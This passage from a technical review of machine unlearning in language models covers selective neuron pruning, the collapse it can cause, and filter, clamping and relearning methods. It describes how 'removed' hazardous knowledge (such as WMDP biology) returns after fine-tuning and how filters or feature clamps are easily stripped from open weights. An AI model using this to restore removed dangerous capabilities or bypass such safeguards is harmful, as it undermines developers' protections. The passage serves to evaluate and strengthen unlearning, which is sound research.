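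Mao and colleagues did not delete these neurons, but two other studies ran similar experiments. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed a few individual weights that earlier work had linked to activation spikes. Perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B, and also rose drastically in OLMo-1B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each weight is an entry in one neuron's output column of $W_{\text{down}}$, so pruning that neuron would also delete the weight. In five other models, they chose weights by size alone, and zeroing them had no measurable effect.

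*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that closing the gates of five neurons made LLaVA-1.5-7B collapse, while closing the gates of five random neurons had a negligible effect. The model's language component is derived from Llama-2-7B. Closing a neuron's gate sets its activation to zero, as pruning does, so this is probably the most direct evidence that deleting a few neurons can cause a collapse.

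Some models are less fragile. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) zeroed the gate and up units that reacted most to noise in the input. Zeroing ten raised perplexity from 17.9 to 73.6 in Llama-3.2-1B, but only from 13.5 to 16.5 in Llama-3.2-3B. Their main result is that masking as few as three "neurons" destroys a 72-billion-parameter model, but they define neurons differently. They count over 1.1 billion in that model, several hundred times the number of feed-forward neurons as defined here.

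In Llama-3.2-1B, masking any three of four critical units left perplexity below 25, but masking all four raised it to 1.6 million. If feed-forward neurons behave the same way, testing deletions one at a time would miss the damage they cause together. This might also explain why Llama-2-7B still worked after one pruning step but not after two.

### How the score could pick them

A neuron that fires at the start of every text, whatever its topic, should score close to 1, so it is unclear why selective pruning would delete it. One possible reason is the constant $\epsilon$ in the score, combined with a difference in text length. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1,000 on the first token of each text and zero elsewhere. If forget texts average 50 tokens and retain texts 100, its mean absolute activation is 20 on the forget set and 10 on the retain set, so it scores 2.0.

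A real specialist may have small activations, such as 0.008 on the forget set and 0.0004 on the retain set. Its true ratio is 20, but with $\epsilon=0.01$ it scores only 0.77, so the neuron that supports the whole model ranks above it. If this is the cause of the damage, the remedies are a smaller $\epsilon$ and texts of equal length in both sets.

This would also explain why Li, Sun and Weng's models survived pruning in only one direction. Swapping the two datasets would change the neuron's score from 2.0 to 0.5, so the neuron would not be pruned.

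Fixing the neuron at its average activation instead of zero would not help. Sun and colleagues used the average only for the tokens where massive activations occur, but a pruned neuron has to take the same value on every token. In the example, the neuron's retain average is 10, which would leave the first token 990 short and add an unwanted 10 to all the others.

### Neurons that serve both skills

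Li, Sun and Weng instead say the nonsense likely occurs because coding and maths share neurons, but they did not test this.

The researchers' evidence for polysemantic neurons is two neurons in Gemma-2B, one in the first layer and one in the last, that responded to both programming keywords and numbers. They ran the model on MBPP and GSM8K, recorded each neuron's gate value before the activation function, and had GPT-4 sort the tokens into categories. They did not test the effect of deleting either neuron.

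Other evidence also suggests that different abilities share parts of the network. Most of the units that SIMU marked as critical for a forget set were also critical for the retain set. Christ and colleagues came closer to a causal test. They deleted all the weights most important for maths, including those that also mattered for general text, and this destroyed other abilities.

But sharing between coding and maths is a poor explanation for this failure. A neuron that is equally active on coding and maths scores about 1 and is unlikely to be among the 46 deleted. For sharing to explain the failure, the deleted neurons would have to serve both coding and something that maths problems barely use, such as ordinary prose. That is possible, because GSM8K is a very narrow retain set, but losing 46 such neurons would probably make the model somewhat worse, not incoherent. Neurons with enormous activations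 seem a more likely cause of both collapses, although neither team reports checking which neurons it deleted.

### Telling the causes apart

The quickest test is to run a few texts through the pruned model and look for massive activations, which Sun and colleagues define as entries above 100 and roughly 1,000 times the median. If these were present before pruning but are now missing, the engineer can restore the few deleted neurons with the largest peak activations. If the model recovers, deleting those neurons caused the damage.

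Damage from deleting polysemantic neurons should instead grow gradually as more neurons are deleted, affect some abilities more than others, and shrink only a little when the engineer restores any five neurons. Adding text to the retain set that uses the damaged ability should also lower the responsible neurons' scores. This would barely change the score of a neuron that fires at the start of every text, because the retain set already activates it.

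Both problems can occur in the same model. It therefore makes sense to rule out the collapse first, then look for narrower damage.

### Neuron Adjust

Deleting a polysemantic neuron removes all of its functions. Li, Sun and Weng's Neuron Adjust instead changes the neuron's value only when that value looks typical of the forget set. It works on the pre-activation $v$, which in a gated layer is the gate's value before $\sigma$ is applied.

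Before use, the engineer runs the model on both datasets and fits a normal distribution to each neuron's pre-activations, with mean $\mu_f$ and standard deviation $\sigma_f$ on the forget set, and $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ on the retain set. The method then selects the neurons with the largest $\mu_f-\mu_r$. While the model runs, it does the following for each selected neuron:

1. Calculate the density of $v$ under each distribution, $p_f$ and $p_r$.
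2. If $p_r\ge p_f$, leave $v$ alone.
3. Otherwise, with probability $p_f/(p_f+p_r)$, replace $v$ with

$$v'=\mu_r-\sigma_r\,\frac{v-\mu_f}{\sigma_f}.$$

The replacement for $v$ is as many standard deviations from the retain mean as $v$ is from the forget mean, but on the opposite side. For example, if $\mu_f=2$, $\sigma_f=0.5$, $\mu_r=0$ and $\sigma_r=1$, a value of 2.5 is one standard deviation above the forget mean, so its replacement is −1.0, one standard deviation below the retain mean. The forget and retain densities at 2.5 are about 0.48 and 0.018, so the value is replaced about 97% of the time. After SiLU, the gate's value drops from 2.31 to −0.27.

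Li, Sun and Weng used Neuron Adjust on 0.5%, 1.5% and 3.0% of the neurons. Adjusting more neurons caused more forgetting with little effect on MMLU, although models meant to retain their coding ability lost a little of it. Neuron Adjust also avoided the nonsense that pruning produced when coding was the skill to be removed.

It was less selective with human languages. Using 5% of the neurons in Llama-3-8B, it removed English, Spanish or Hindi with little damage to other languages, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also substantially damaged at least one other language. Li, Sun and Weng suggest that the model uses shared neuron values for these languages.

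The method treats each neuron separately, so it may adjust some neurons on a history question just because their values resemble those for coding. Li, Sun and Weng acknowledge that it isn't guaranteed to avoid such side effects. Anyone who has the weights can also leave the adjustment out, as with CRU's gates.

### Key Space Detection

Li, Sun and Weng's other method, Key Space Detection, looks at a whole layer at once. It takes the list of neuron activations at the last token of each forget-set query and calculates the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of every entry. These define a box that contains an activation list only if every entry $a_i$ satisfies

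$$\mu_i-\alpha\sigma_i<a_i<\mu_i+\alpha\sigma_i.$$

At each token the model generates, the method checks whether the activations in the last feed-forward layer are inside the box. If they are, it stops the model and prints "Your query is not valid."

The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the box. In Llama-3-8B, a box built from maths queries contained nearly all of them at $\alpha=15$. It still excluded all the coding queries at $\alpha=20$, but included some at higher values.

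Fifteen standard deviations is surprisingly wide, because a box of five would contain over 99% of the queries if the layer's 14,336 activations were independent and normally distributed. Real activations must therefore have much heavier tails than a normal distribution, and a single extreme activation puts a query outside the box.

When Li, Sun and Weng targeted math and coding skills in Llama-3-70B, accuracy fell from 47.5% to 8.1% on GSM8K, a math benchmark, and from 61.1% to 0.5% on MBPP, a coding benchmark. Accuracy on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, fell only from 64.9% to 64.8%. Either of their two methods took less than 15 minutes to set up on Llama-3-8B with one graphics card.

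However, Key Space Detection blocks queries and removes nothing from the weights. The 0.5% on MBPP measures how often the filter lets a query through and the model solves it, rather than the model's underlying ability. The filter might miss a coding request that looks different from the short problems in MBPP. Li, Sun and Weng also tested on MBPP+, which adds stricter checks of the programs but no new ways of asking for them. They note that the queries for a skill may not form a neat box, so the filter can block unrelated ones. They also have no automatic way to choose $\alpha$.

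Despite these limits, it is a reasonable choice for a developer who controls access to the model and mainly wants to preserve its other abilities, but it is no use if the model's weights are public.

### Clamping sparse-autoencoder features

If neurons are polysemantic, the features of a sparse autoencoder may separate skills better. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* applied the same contrast between forget and retain text to the features of an autoencoder at layer 7 of Gemma-2-2B. The researchers discarded any feature that fired on safe biology text more often than a threshold, such as one token in 10,000. From the rest, they selected the five or ten that fired most often on hazardous biology text.

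They tested two ways of using these features. Clamp Prime sets a selected feature to a large negative value whenever it rises above a small threshold. Refusal Clamp leaves the selected features alone, but when any of them fires, it sets a separate feature associated with refusing requests to a fixed value. The table compares both with RMU, the fine-tuning method that scrambles a model's internal vectors.

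| Method | Hazardous biology | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Guessing would score 25%, so Refusal Clamp removed nearly all the measurable hazardous knowledge. In the researchers' own results, both clamps lowered general accuracy and RMU did not, which contradicts their claim of fewer side effects than RMU. The general test has only 725 questions from four MMLU subjects, so each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The researchers say the model's weights must stay private because the clamps are trivial to remove.

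### Checks to run after pruning

The random control from the layer sweep is also useful for the finished edit, with the same number of deletions in each layer and several random samples. If selective pruning harms general ability more than random pruning does, the scoring method is selecting neurons that other abilities depend on. The opposite result is less reassuring, because random pruning almost never deletes a critical neuron. A random 1% of Llama-2-7B's feed-forward neurons would include at least one of Mao's two neurons only about 2% of the time. The control is more informative if the random neurons are about as active on the retain set as the pruned ones, because many neurons are nearly silent and deleting them does almost nothing.

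The engineer should also test abilities that the retain set doesn't cover. MMLU is a sensible start, but it is multiple-choice, and such tests can miss severe damage. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the critical weights in OLMo-7B, its accuracy on easy science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, while its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold. The model didn't have to write anything in this test, because its answer was taken to be whichever of the four options it gave the highest probability. Perplexity on ordinary text reveals this kind of damage, as do tests that need a written answer, such as maths problems, translation or a short summary.

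Reading some of the model's output is cheap and catches problems that automatic measures miss. In the Llama-2 collapse, the share of outputs rated toxic stayed at zero, which looks like success until one sees that the text was garbled. Twenty or so continuations of neutral prompts after each pruning step should be enough to spot repetition or nonsense. The unpruned model can help by calculating the perplexity of the pruned model's text, which should rise sharply if the text stops making sense. (Repetitive text can have low perplexity, so this doesn't replace reading it.)

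Finally, the engineer can keep a list of protected neurons that pruning must never delete. To find the layers that produce massive activations, Mao and colleagues ran random tokens through the model and looked for a feed-forward output with an entry above 100 and more than ten times the median. Within such a layer, the neurons to protect are those that add the most to the output on the first token:

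```python
# a: the layer's neuron activations on the first token
# W: its output matrix, with one column per neuron
size = a.abs() * W.norm(dim=0)
scores[layer][size.topk(10).indices] = float("-inf")
```

This should be done for every layer that meets the test. *Sparse Neuron Ablation* found four critical units in LLaVA's output projections, two of them near the end of the network, about where massive activations fade in Llama-2-7B. Random texts of a few tokens may miss neurons that respond to full stops or line breaks, so some ordinary text is worth including as well.

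Protecting ten neurons in a few layers can hardly reduce forgetting, because they are a small share of the model. The list should also stay valid for many kinds of text. In OLMo-1B, Subramanian and colleagues found nine weights that produced the largest activation spikes in all 1,000 text samples they tried. But none of these studies tested a protected list with selective pruning, and deleting neurons in earlier layers could still disturb the input that activates the protected ones. The engineer should check the massive activations again after each pruning step and restore the previous weights if the activations have shrunk sharply.

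## Testing whether the removed ability returns after fine-tuning

A pruned model that does badly on the forget set may have lost the ability, or it may have kept most of what the ability needs and lost only the means of using it. Fine-tuning helps to distinguish these cases because a little training can make knowledge that is still in the weights usable again, but it can't supply facts that are missing from both the weights and the training text.

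Pochinkov and Schoots expected pruning to do better than other methods on such a test, but did not run one because of the resources required. They suggested that future work use the anamnesis index, which is based on how many training steps a model needs to regain its original performance on the forget set.

### Relearning after the loss of half the units

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, pruned and retrained three small models: DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2. The first two are compact versions of BERT and GPT-2, with 66 million and 82 million parameters. (The paper gives GPT-2's size as 1.5 billion parameters, but its results cover only 12 layers plus the embeddings. That matches the smallest GPT-2, since the 1.5-billion-parameter version has 48 layers.)

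They first fine-tuned each model for three epochs, or passes through the training data, on named entity recognition. This is the task of marking the names of people, places and organisations in a text. They then ranked the model's units by how differently each one behaved on location names and on other words:

$$r_i=\big|\bar a_i(\text{location})-\bar a_i(\text{other})\big|,$$

where $\bar a_i$ is unit $i$'s average activation. They zeroed the weights of the top half of the units and trained the model on the same task again, for eight epochs.

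The table shows F1 scores for all types of name, averaged over three runs. F1 combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of real names that the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Model and units deleted | Before | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, location units | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, location units | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
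| DistilGPT2, random units | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

Within two epochs of fine-tuning, DistilBERT regained almost 98% of what it had lost. In one run with location names scored separately, F1 fell from 0.959 to 0.049 after pruning, then returned to 0.941 after two epochs and 0.955 after eight. The same thing happened when pruning targeted people's names instead.

This is strong evidence that a small model can recover a task after very heavy pruning, but it does little to show that the knowledge survived. Lo and colleagues retrained the model on the original task data, 14,987 sentences containing 7,140 location names. The model had first learned the task in only three epochs on those data, so it could have learned much of it afresh in the two epochs of retraining. They did not compare its progress with that of a model that had never learned the task.

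The deletion was also not selective. After losing the units for location names, DistilBERT could hardly recognise names of any type. There is no control in which DistilBERT lost random units instead, so losing any half of its units may have the same effect.

DistilGPT2 does have a random control. Deleting random units lowered its F1 by 0.224, while deleting the units identified as important lowered it by only 0.049, so the targeted units can't have been the ones most important to this model's performance. Lo and colleagues argue that random units don't capture coherent concepts, which would explain a slow recovery but not a larger initial loss. The loss may be larger because random deletion damages every layer equally, including the early ones that all later layers depend on. The model's score after eight epochs was also well above its starting score, so it had not finished learning the task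 in the original three epochs, and some of the "recovery" must be new learning.

The ranking also differs from selective pruning in using an absolute difference in averages, so it also selects units with unusually low activation on location names. And the units don't seem to be feed-forward neurons. Lo and colleagues place unit 4148 of DistilBERT in layer 5, which fits 768 units per layer, the length of the token's vector, whereas a feed-forward layer in DistilBERT has 3,072 neurons. Removing 2% or 5% of the feed-forward neurons is a much smaller and more specific edit. It might be easier to undo because more of the network remains, or harder because the deleted neurons are more specialised.

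### Where the concept went

Lo and colleagues also examined which units took over from the pruned ones. They gave each unit a saliency score based on its rank for location names, with the top hundred units scoring 1. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the salient units fell from 22.1% to 9.0% after pruning and retraining, while the share in layer 4, two layers earlier, rose from 13.5% to 20.1%. They conclude that the concept moved to earlier layers.

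Some of this shift would appear even if the remaining units had learned nothing. Saliency is a rank, so deleting the top half moves the rest up. The last two layers held 41% of the salient units before pruning and lost the most, so the other layers now hold a larger share of the remaining units. The most salient individual units were still in the later layers after retraining.

The other two models give less support. In GPT-2, the last layer's share rose from 0.8% to 11.2%, the largest of any layer, while the shares of the other late layers fell. For DistilGPT2, the paper reports that the last layer's share fell from 25.8% to 7.8% after targeted pruning but rose from 7.0% to 28.3% after random pruning. Both experiments began with the same kind of model, so the starting shares should be close, but the starting shares for random pruning closely match the final shares for targeted pruning in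 every layer. This suggests that one pair of columns is reversed. If the targeted pair is reversed, the concept moved towards the last layer of DistilGPT2.

The examples of individual units are stronger evidence that the model learned *something* new. Before pruning, unit 4983 of DistilBERT responded most strongly to surnames such as "Wilcox" and "Navarro". After two epochs of retraining, its top words included "Congo", "Delhi" and "Hague". Unit 4148 initially responded to a mixture of words that included "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After eight epochs it still responded to both, but also to "Maltese" and "Malaysian", so it had gained a new function without losing the old one.

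Lo and colleagues suggest that such units were *primed*, meaning that they took over the deleted concept because they already represented something similar. To test this, they took the five words that most activated each unit before pruning and the five that most activated it after retraining, converted them to word vectors and compared the averages. A similarity of 1 means the two averages point in the same direction, and they treated anything above 0.5 as a meaningful relationship. In DistilBERT, units that strongly represented location names after retraining tended to have high similarity. In DistilGPT2, most units did, whether or not they represented location names, so the result provides little evidence about priming in that model.

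In the experiment on people's names, the last two layers had the highest or joint-highest average saliency after retraining, but their average similarity was only 0.107 and 0.043. Most units in those layers responded to quite different words from before, though some primed units may still exist there. Lo and colleagues warn against drawing a definite link between saliency and similarity.

Priming would be a problem for pruning even if it explains only part of the recovery, because selective pruning deliberately spares neurons that serve both the forget set and the retain set, and those are natural candidates to take over the removed skill. Priming also means that someone monitoring a retrained model for the return of a skill has to score all its neurons again, since checking only the pruned layers could miss the skill's new location.

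### Several sets of neurons for one fact

A model may also recover because it never depended on the deleted neurons alone. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, looked for facts that a model stores more than once. They give the example of a fact with ten knowledge neurons. Suppressing two of them, or a different three, barely changes the probability of the right answer. Suppressing all five lowers it substantially, so either set is enough to express the fact.

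*Degenerate knowledge neurons* are different sets of neurons that can store the same fact. The term comes from biology, where it describes different structures that can do the same job. Each set may also help to store other facts, so the sets are not exact copies. Deleting one set might therefore leave the target fact intact and damage something unrelated.

Searching for such sets takes a lot of computation, because ten neurons have 1,024 possible subsets and the number doubles with each additional neuron. The 2023 experiments therefore looked only for pairs of single neurons; a group of ten has 45. A pair qualified if suppressing either neuron alone lowered the answer's probability by no more than a small threshold, while suppressing both lowered it by more than a larger one. Chen and colleagues found such pairs in multilingual versions of BERT and GPT, and also in the ordinary BERT and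 GPT-2, so the duplication doesn't come only from a model learning the same fact in several languages.

The follow-up, *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), allowed sets of any size. It grouped strongly connected knowledge neurons, then kept the groups that could express the fact by themselves. In GPT-2, suppressing some but not all of a fact's sets reduced the probability of the answer by an average of 9.32%. Suppressing all the sets reduced it by 55.60%.

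| Number of sets for the fact | Drop when some are suppressed | Drop when all are suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.9% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 44% |
| 4 | 12% | 92% |
| 5 | 11% | 53% |
| 6 | 3.1% | 32% |
| 7 | 7.8% | 61% |

These changes are relative. A 55.60% drop would lower an answer's probability from 0.60 to about 0.27, so even suppressing every set the search found often leaves much of the fact in place. The search may also have missed some sets.

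The contrast between the two columns is large, partly because the method keeps only groups that can produce the answer alone. In the same comparison, when Chen and colleagues applied the earlier 2023 method to GPT-2, suppressing both neurons of a pair reduced the answer's probability by only 0.9%. Those pairs are poor evidence that facts are stored twice, and the evidence for duplication comes mainly from the larger sets.

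Methods that score neurons by deleting them one at a time, such as Zero-Out, give misleading scores when two sets of neurons encode the same knowledge. Activation scores don't have this problem. If both sets fire on the forget text and rarely fire on the retain text, both get high scores and the engineer deletes both. A set is most likely to remain if it also encodes other knowledge, because its activity on the retain text lowers its score.

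If the neurons left after pruning can still produce the right answer unaided, an ordinary test will show that pruning failed. If they only weakly support it, the test can be misleading. For example, pruning might lower the probability of the right answer from 0.60 to 0.10, so that a wrong answer becomes more likely. The model would appear to have lost the knowledge, but a few training steps that strengthen the remaining neurons could make the right answer the most likely again. McGrath and colleagues found that later layers can also compensate for a deletion without any training. Fine-tuning could build on that partial repair.

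Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning uses degenerate neurons. When Chen and colleagues taught GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B new facts, the neurons with the largest weight changes overlapped more with the degenerate sets than with knowledge neurons in general or with random neurons. Training only the degenerate sets was enough to teach the models the new facts, and it preserved old facts better than training the whole model. But the models were undamaged and the facts were new, so these experiments don't show whether training can restore a fact through one set of neurons after another set has been deleted.

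### Telling hidden knowledge from new learning

Most relearning tests, like Lo's, are flawed because the training data contain the answers. If a model loses its ability to write Python and regains it after training on a thousand Python files, the files may have taught it Python. Counting the training steps doesn't show whether the model learned Python afresh or still had hidden knowledge of it, because nobody knows in advance how many steps each would take.

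Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this by training on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others. They start from a strict definition of removal. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights after training, $U$ the unlearning method, and $Y$ the answer to a question. The method has fully removed the answer if

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

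where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the edited weights give no clue to the answer. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Had it been founded in 1949, the original model would have learned that date instead, but the edited model should look the same in either case, apart from the ordinary randomness of training.

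Nobody can measure this directly in a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They collect facts that can't be worked out from one another and split them at random into a training group $T$ and a validation group $V$. The unlearning method has to remove both groups. Deeb and Roger then fine-tune the edited model on $T$ and test it on $V$, a procedure they call *retraining on T*.

Learning the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so if accuracy on $V$ rises well above guessing, the edited model must still have contained those facts, and training on $T$ must have made them accessible again. If accuracy stays near chance, the facts are probably gone, although a better attack might still recover them. The method's developer therefore wants accuracy on $V$ to be as low as possible even after the best attack.

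The design also addresses an objection to relearning tests. A model might lose everything it knew about a subject yet relearn it quickly because it still has the surrounding knowledge. This is a fair criticism of counting training steps, but it is much weaker when the facts are independent, because a model can't use surrounding knowledge to work out whether the right year is 1948 or 1949.

### Recovery after other kinds of unlearning

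Deeb and Roger did not test pruning. They tested three methods that train the model further, mainly on Llama 3 8B:

- Gradient difference trains the model to do worse on the forget set and better on the retain set.
- RMU scrambles the model's internal vectors on forget-set text.
- Random incorrect answers trains the model on false versions of the facts.

They used three collections of facts that models learn in their original training: the years of major twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and questions from WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge. For MMLU, they put subjects with little shared information into separate groups. They also filtered WMDP because some of its questions tested skills or relied on the same information as other questions.

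Each experiment used 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the retraining and the final test used multiple-choice questions, so that a method could not succeed by disrupting only one format. Deeb and Roger applied each method as strongly as they could without reducing accuracy on the knowledge meant to be kept by more than 5% of its original value.

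RMU and gradient difference reduced accuracy on the forgotten facts, and training on incorrect answers reduced it less. Retraining then brought most of it back. Deeb and Roger measure this with

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after retraining}}.$$

Every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% on the facts from original training, so the methods had mostly hidden those facts rather than removed them.

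The recovery rate slightly overstates how much the model has recovered, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. If the original model scores 60% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scores 52.8%. But a model that knew nothing would score about 25%, a recovery rate of 42%. If we count only the part of each score above chance, the unlearned model has still recovered 79% of the original's knowledge.

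Deeb and Roger also taught the model random birthdays for invented people in a separate round of fine-tuning, then made it unlearn them. These facts were much harder to bring back than facts from the original training. Deeb and Roger warn that tests on recently taught facts may exaggerate how well unlearning works. TOFU and the invented profiles used to test MANU have this weakness. An engineer who wants to know whether pruning removes knowledge from original training should test it on that kind of knowledge.

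In another check, the researchers taught the birthdays to one group of layers and tried to unlearn them by changing a different group. This time, retraining did recover them. This matters for pruning because an engineer may prune only some layers, which can stop the model from giving an answer while leaving the layers that store it untouched.

These figures can't be carried over to selective pruning, because fine-tuning makes small changes to many weights, whereas pruning removes some neurons entirely and may well destroy more information. But the methods that failed this test also looked successful before retraining, so a low score straight after pruning is not evidence that the ability was removed. The closest result for a pruning-like edit comes from Muizz and colleagues, whose image classifiers, edited by weakening weights, relearned a class much faster than a network that had never seen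 it.

### A relearning test for a pruned model

Deeb and Roger's design would work for pruning with few changes, and it doesn't require the expensive retraining that put Pochinkov and Schoots off. Fine-tuning on 628 short questions takes very little computation compared with training a model. For factual knowledge, the test could run as follows:

1. Collect several hundred independent facts that the model knows, and split them into five groups.
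2. Write ordinary prose about all five groups, use it as the forget set, and prune.
3. Check that the model now fails on questions about all the groups and still performs well on general tests.
4. Fine-tune the pruned model on questions from four groups and test it on the fifth.
5. Restore the pruned weights and repeat until each group has been the held-out one.

The forget set has to include the held-out facts. If the engineer prunes using four groups of facts and tests on the fifth, the model may answer correctly because nobody tried to remove the fifth group.

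Rotating the groups also reduces noise. A score near 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points on one group of 157 questions, and about 1.8 points on all five groups, or 785 questions.

The original model should go through the same fine-tuning, because practice with the question format may raise its score too. A randomly pruned model is another useful comparison. Pruning does some general damage and fine-tuning repairs some of it, so the randomly pruned model shows how much of the improvement comes from repairing general damage.

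The most important control is a model that was never trained on the facts. Training one from scratch is rarely practical, but the engineer can approximate it by testing the original model on facts it could not have learned, such as events after its training data ended. If fine-tuning the model on four-fifths of these events raises its score on the rest above chance, the questions contain clues to the answers, perhaps because the correct options tend to be longer. The main test will then overstate recovery.

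An invented example shows how to read the results.

| Model | Held-out facts before fine-tuning | Held-out facts after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 72% |
| Pruned model A | 30% | 66% |
| Pruned model B | 30% | 33% |
| Control that never knew the facts | 26% | 29% |

Before fine-tuning, A and B look the same. The share of hidden knowledge is

$$\frac{A_{\text{pruned}}-A_{\text{control}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{control}}},$$

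with all three accuracies measured after fine-tuning. This gives 37/43, or 86%, for model A and 4/43, or 9%, for model B. Pruning hid the facts in A and removed nearly all of them in B. Using the control as the floor takes care of guessing and of any clues in the questions.

The fine-tuning has to be a serious attempt at recovery. Deeb and Roger tried a variety of learning rates and kept the one that recovered the most. A single unsuccessful attempt may only mean that the learning rate was too low to restore the ability or high enough to damage the model. Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, and low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small addition to each weight matrix, are both worth trying because some defences withstand only one of them.

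Low-rank fine-tuning can revive deleted neurons, whereas full fine-tuning can't revive a neuron whose input and output weights are all zero. Low-rank fine-tuning adds a product of two thin matrices to the output matrix, and training that product to adjust the surviving neurons' columns also puts non-zero values in the deleted neurons' columns. In an ungated GELU layer, gradients can then reach a deleted neuron's input side, and it begins to fire again. A ReLU neuron should stay off, as should a gated neuron whose gate, up and output weights are all zero. If the ability returns, the engineer can zero the same neurons again and repeat the test. A large drop in performance would mean the revived neurons were responsible, and no drop would mean that other neurons now produce the ability.

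### Testing a skill

Skills are harder to test this way because learning one part of a skill can help with the others. A model that has truly forgotten Python can learn to write loops from one set of programs and then write them in another. Better performance on held-out programs would not prove that the skill had survived pruning. Deeb and Roger removed the skill-based questions from WMDP for the same reason.

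One solution is to test arbitrary details that a programmer has to know. For example, Python's string method `find` returns −1 when it finds nothing, while `index` raises an error. A model couldn't infer this from knowing how loops or indentation work. An engineer could collect several hundred such details from different libraries, fine-tune the pruned model on most of them and test it on the rest. This would show whether factual knowledge of the language survived, but not whether the model could still plan a program.

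Another test is to fine-tune the pruned model on text unrelated to the removed skill, such as recipes or news. If a model pruned of its coding ability can write working programs again afterwards, the training can't have taught it how, so the ability must have been there all along. The test also reflects common practice, since people often adapt public models to new purposes without trying to restore a removed skill. But fine-tuning on unrelated text is a weak attack, and a model that passes this test may still fail a more direct one.

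The most complete test compares learning speeds. The engineer trains two small models from scratch on the same mixture, except that one model's data excludes Python. After pruning Python from the model that learned it, the engineer fine-tunes both on the same Python files. If the pruned model reaches a given accuracy in 200 steps and the other needs 2,000, much of the Python ability survived pruning. If their learning curves coincide, pruning worked about as well as never teaching Python. Both models should know other programming languages, since otherwise the pruned one would have an advantage unrelated to Python. The test requires two training runs, so it is only practical for small models, and the result may not hold for larger ones.

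All these tests check whether the ability is still in the weights. But someone with a good set of Python files can teach Python to almost any capable model, however thorough the removal was. A second kind of test would measure how much data and computation that teaching takes, and it should train on the full forget set. Lo's experiment is closer to this second kind, and its result is discouraging, since small models relearned a simple task in two epochs on about 15,000 sentences.

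### Confining knowledge during training

Selective pruning is applied after ordinary training has determined where knowledge and skills are stored. If a skill is spread across shared neurons, or a fact is stored in several sets of neurons, no scoring method can isolate it cleanly. Selective gradient masking, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, instead confines a body of knowledge to chosen parameters during training by blocking the updates that would write it into the rest of the network. The developer can then delete those parameters.

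This removes the need to search for the right neurons afterwards. It should also leave fewer duplicates and primed neurons elsewhere, because the rest of the network has had less chance to learn the material. Relearning the material would then be closer to learning it for the first time.

Boglioni and colleagues found that the email addresses they had planted were harder to recover when unlearning changed only the weights that held them, which supports the idea that knowing where information is stored helps. But planting invented details is simpler than confining a subject such as biology to known locations, because much of its knowledge overlaps with chemistry and medicine.

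Masking has drawbacks that pruning avoids. The developer has to decide what to confine before training begins and find the relevant text in an enormous training set. The rest of the network can still learn from any text the developer misses, and deleting the chosen parameters would not remove that knowledge. Masking also can't be applied to a model that has already been trained. Selective pruning needs only the trained weights and two samples of text, so an engineer can try it on any open model and then use the held-out facts to test whether the knowledge is gone.
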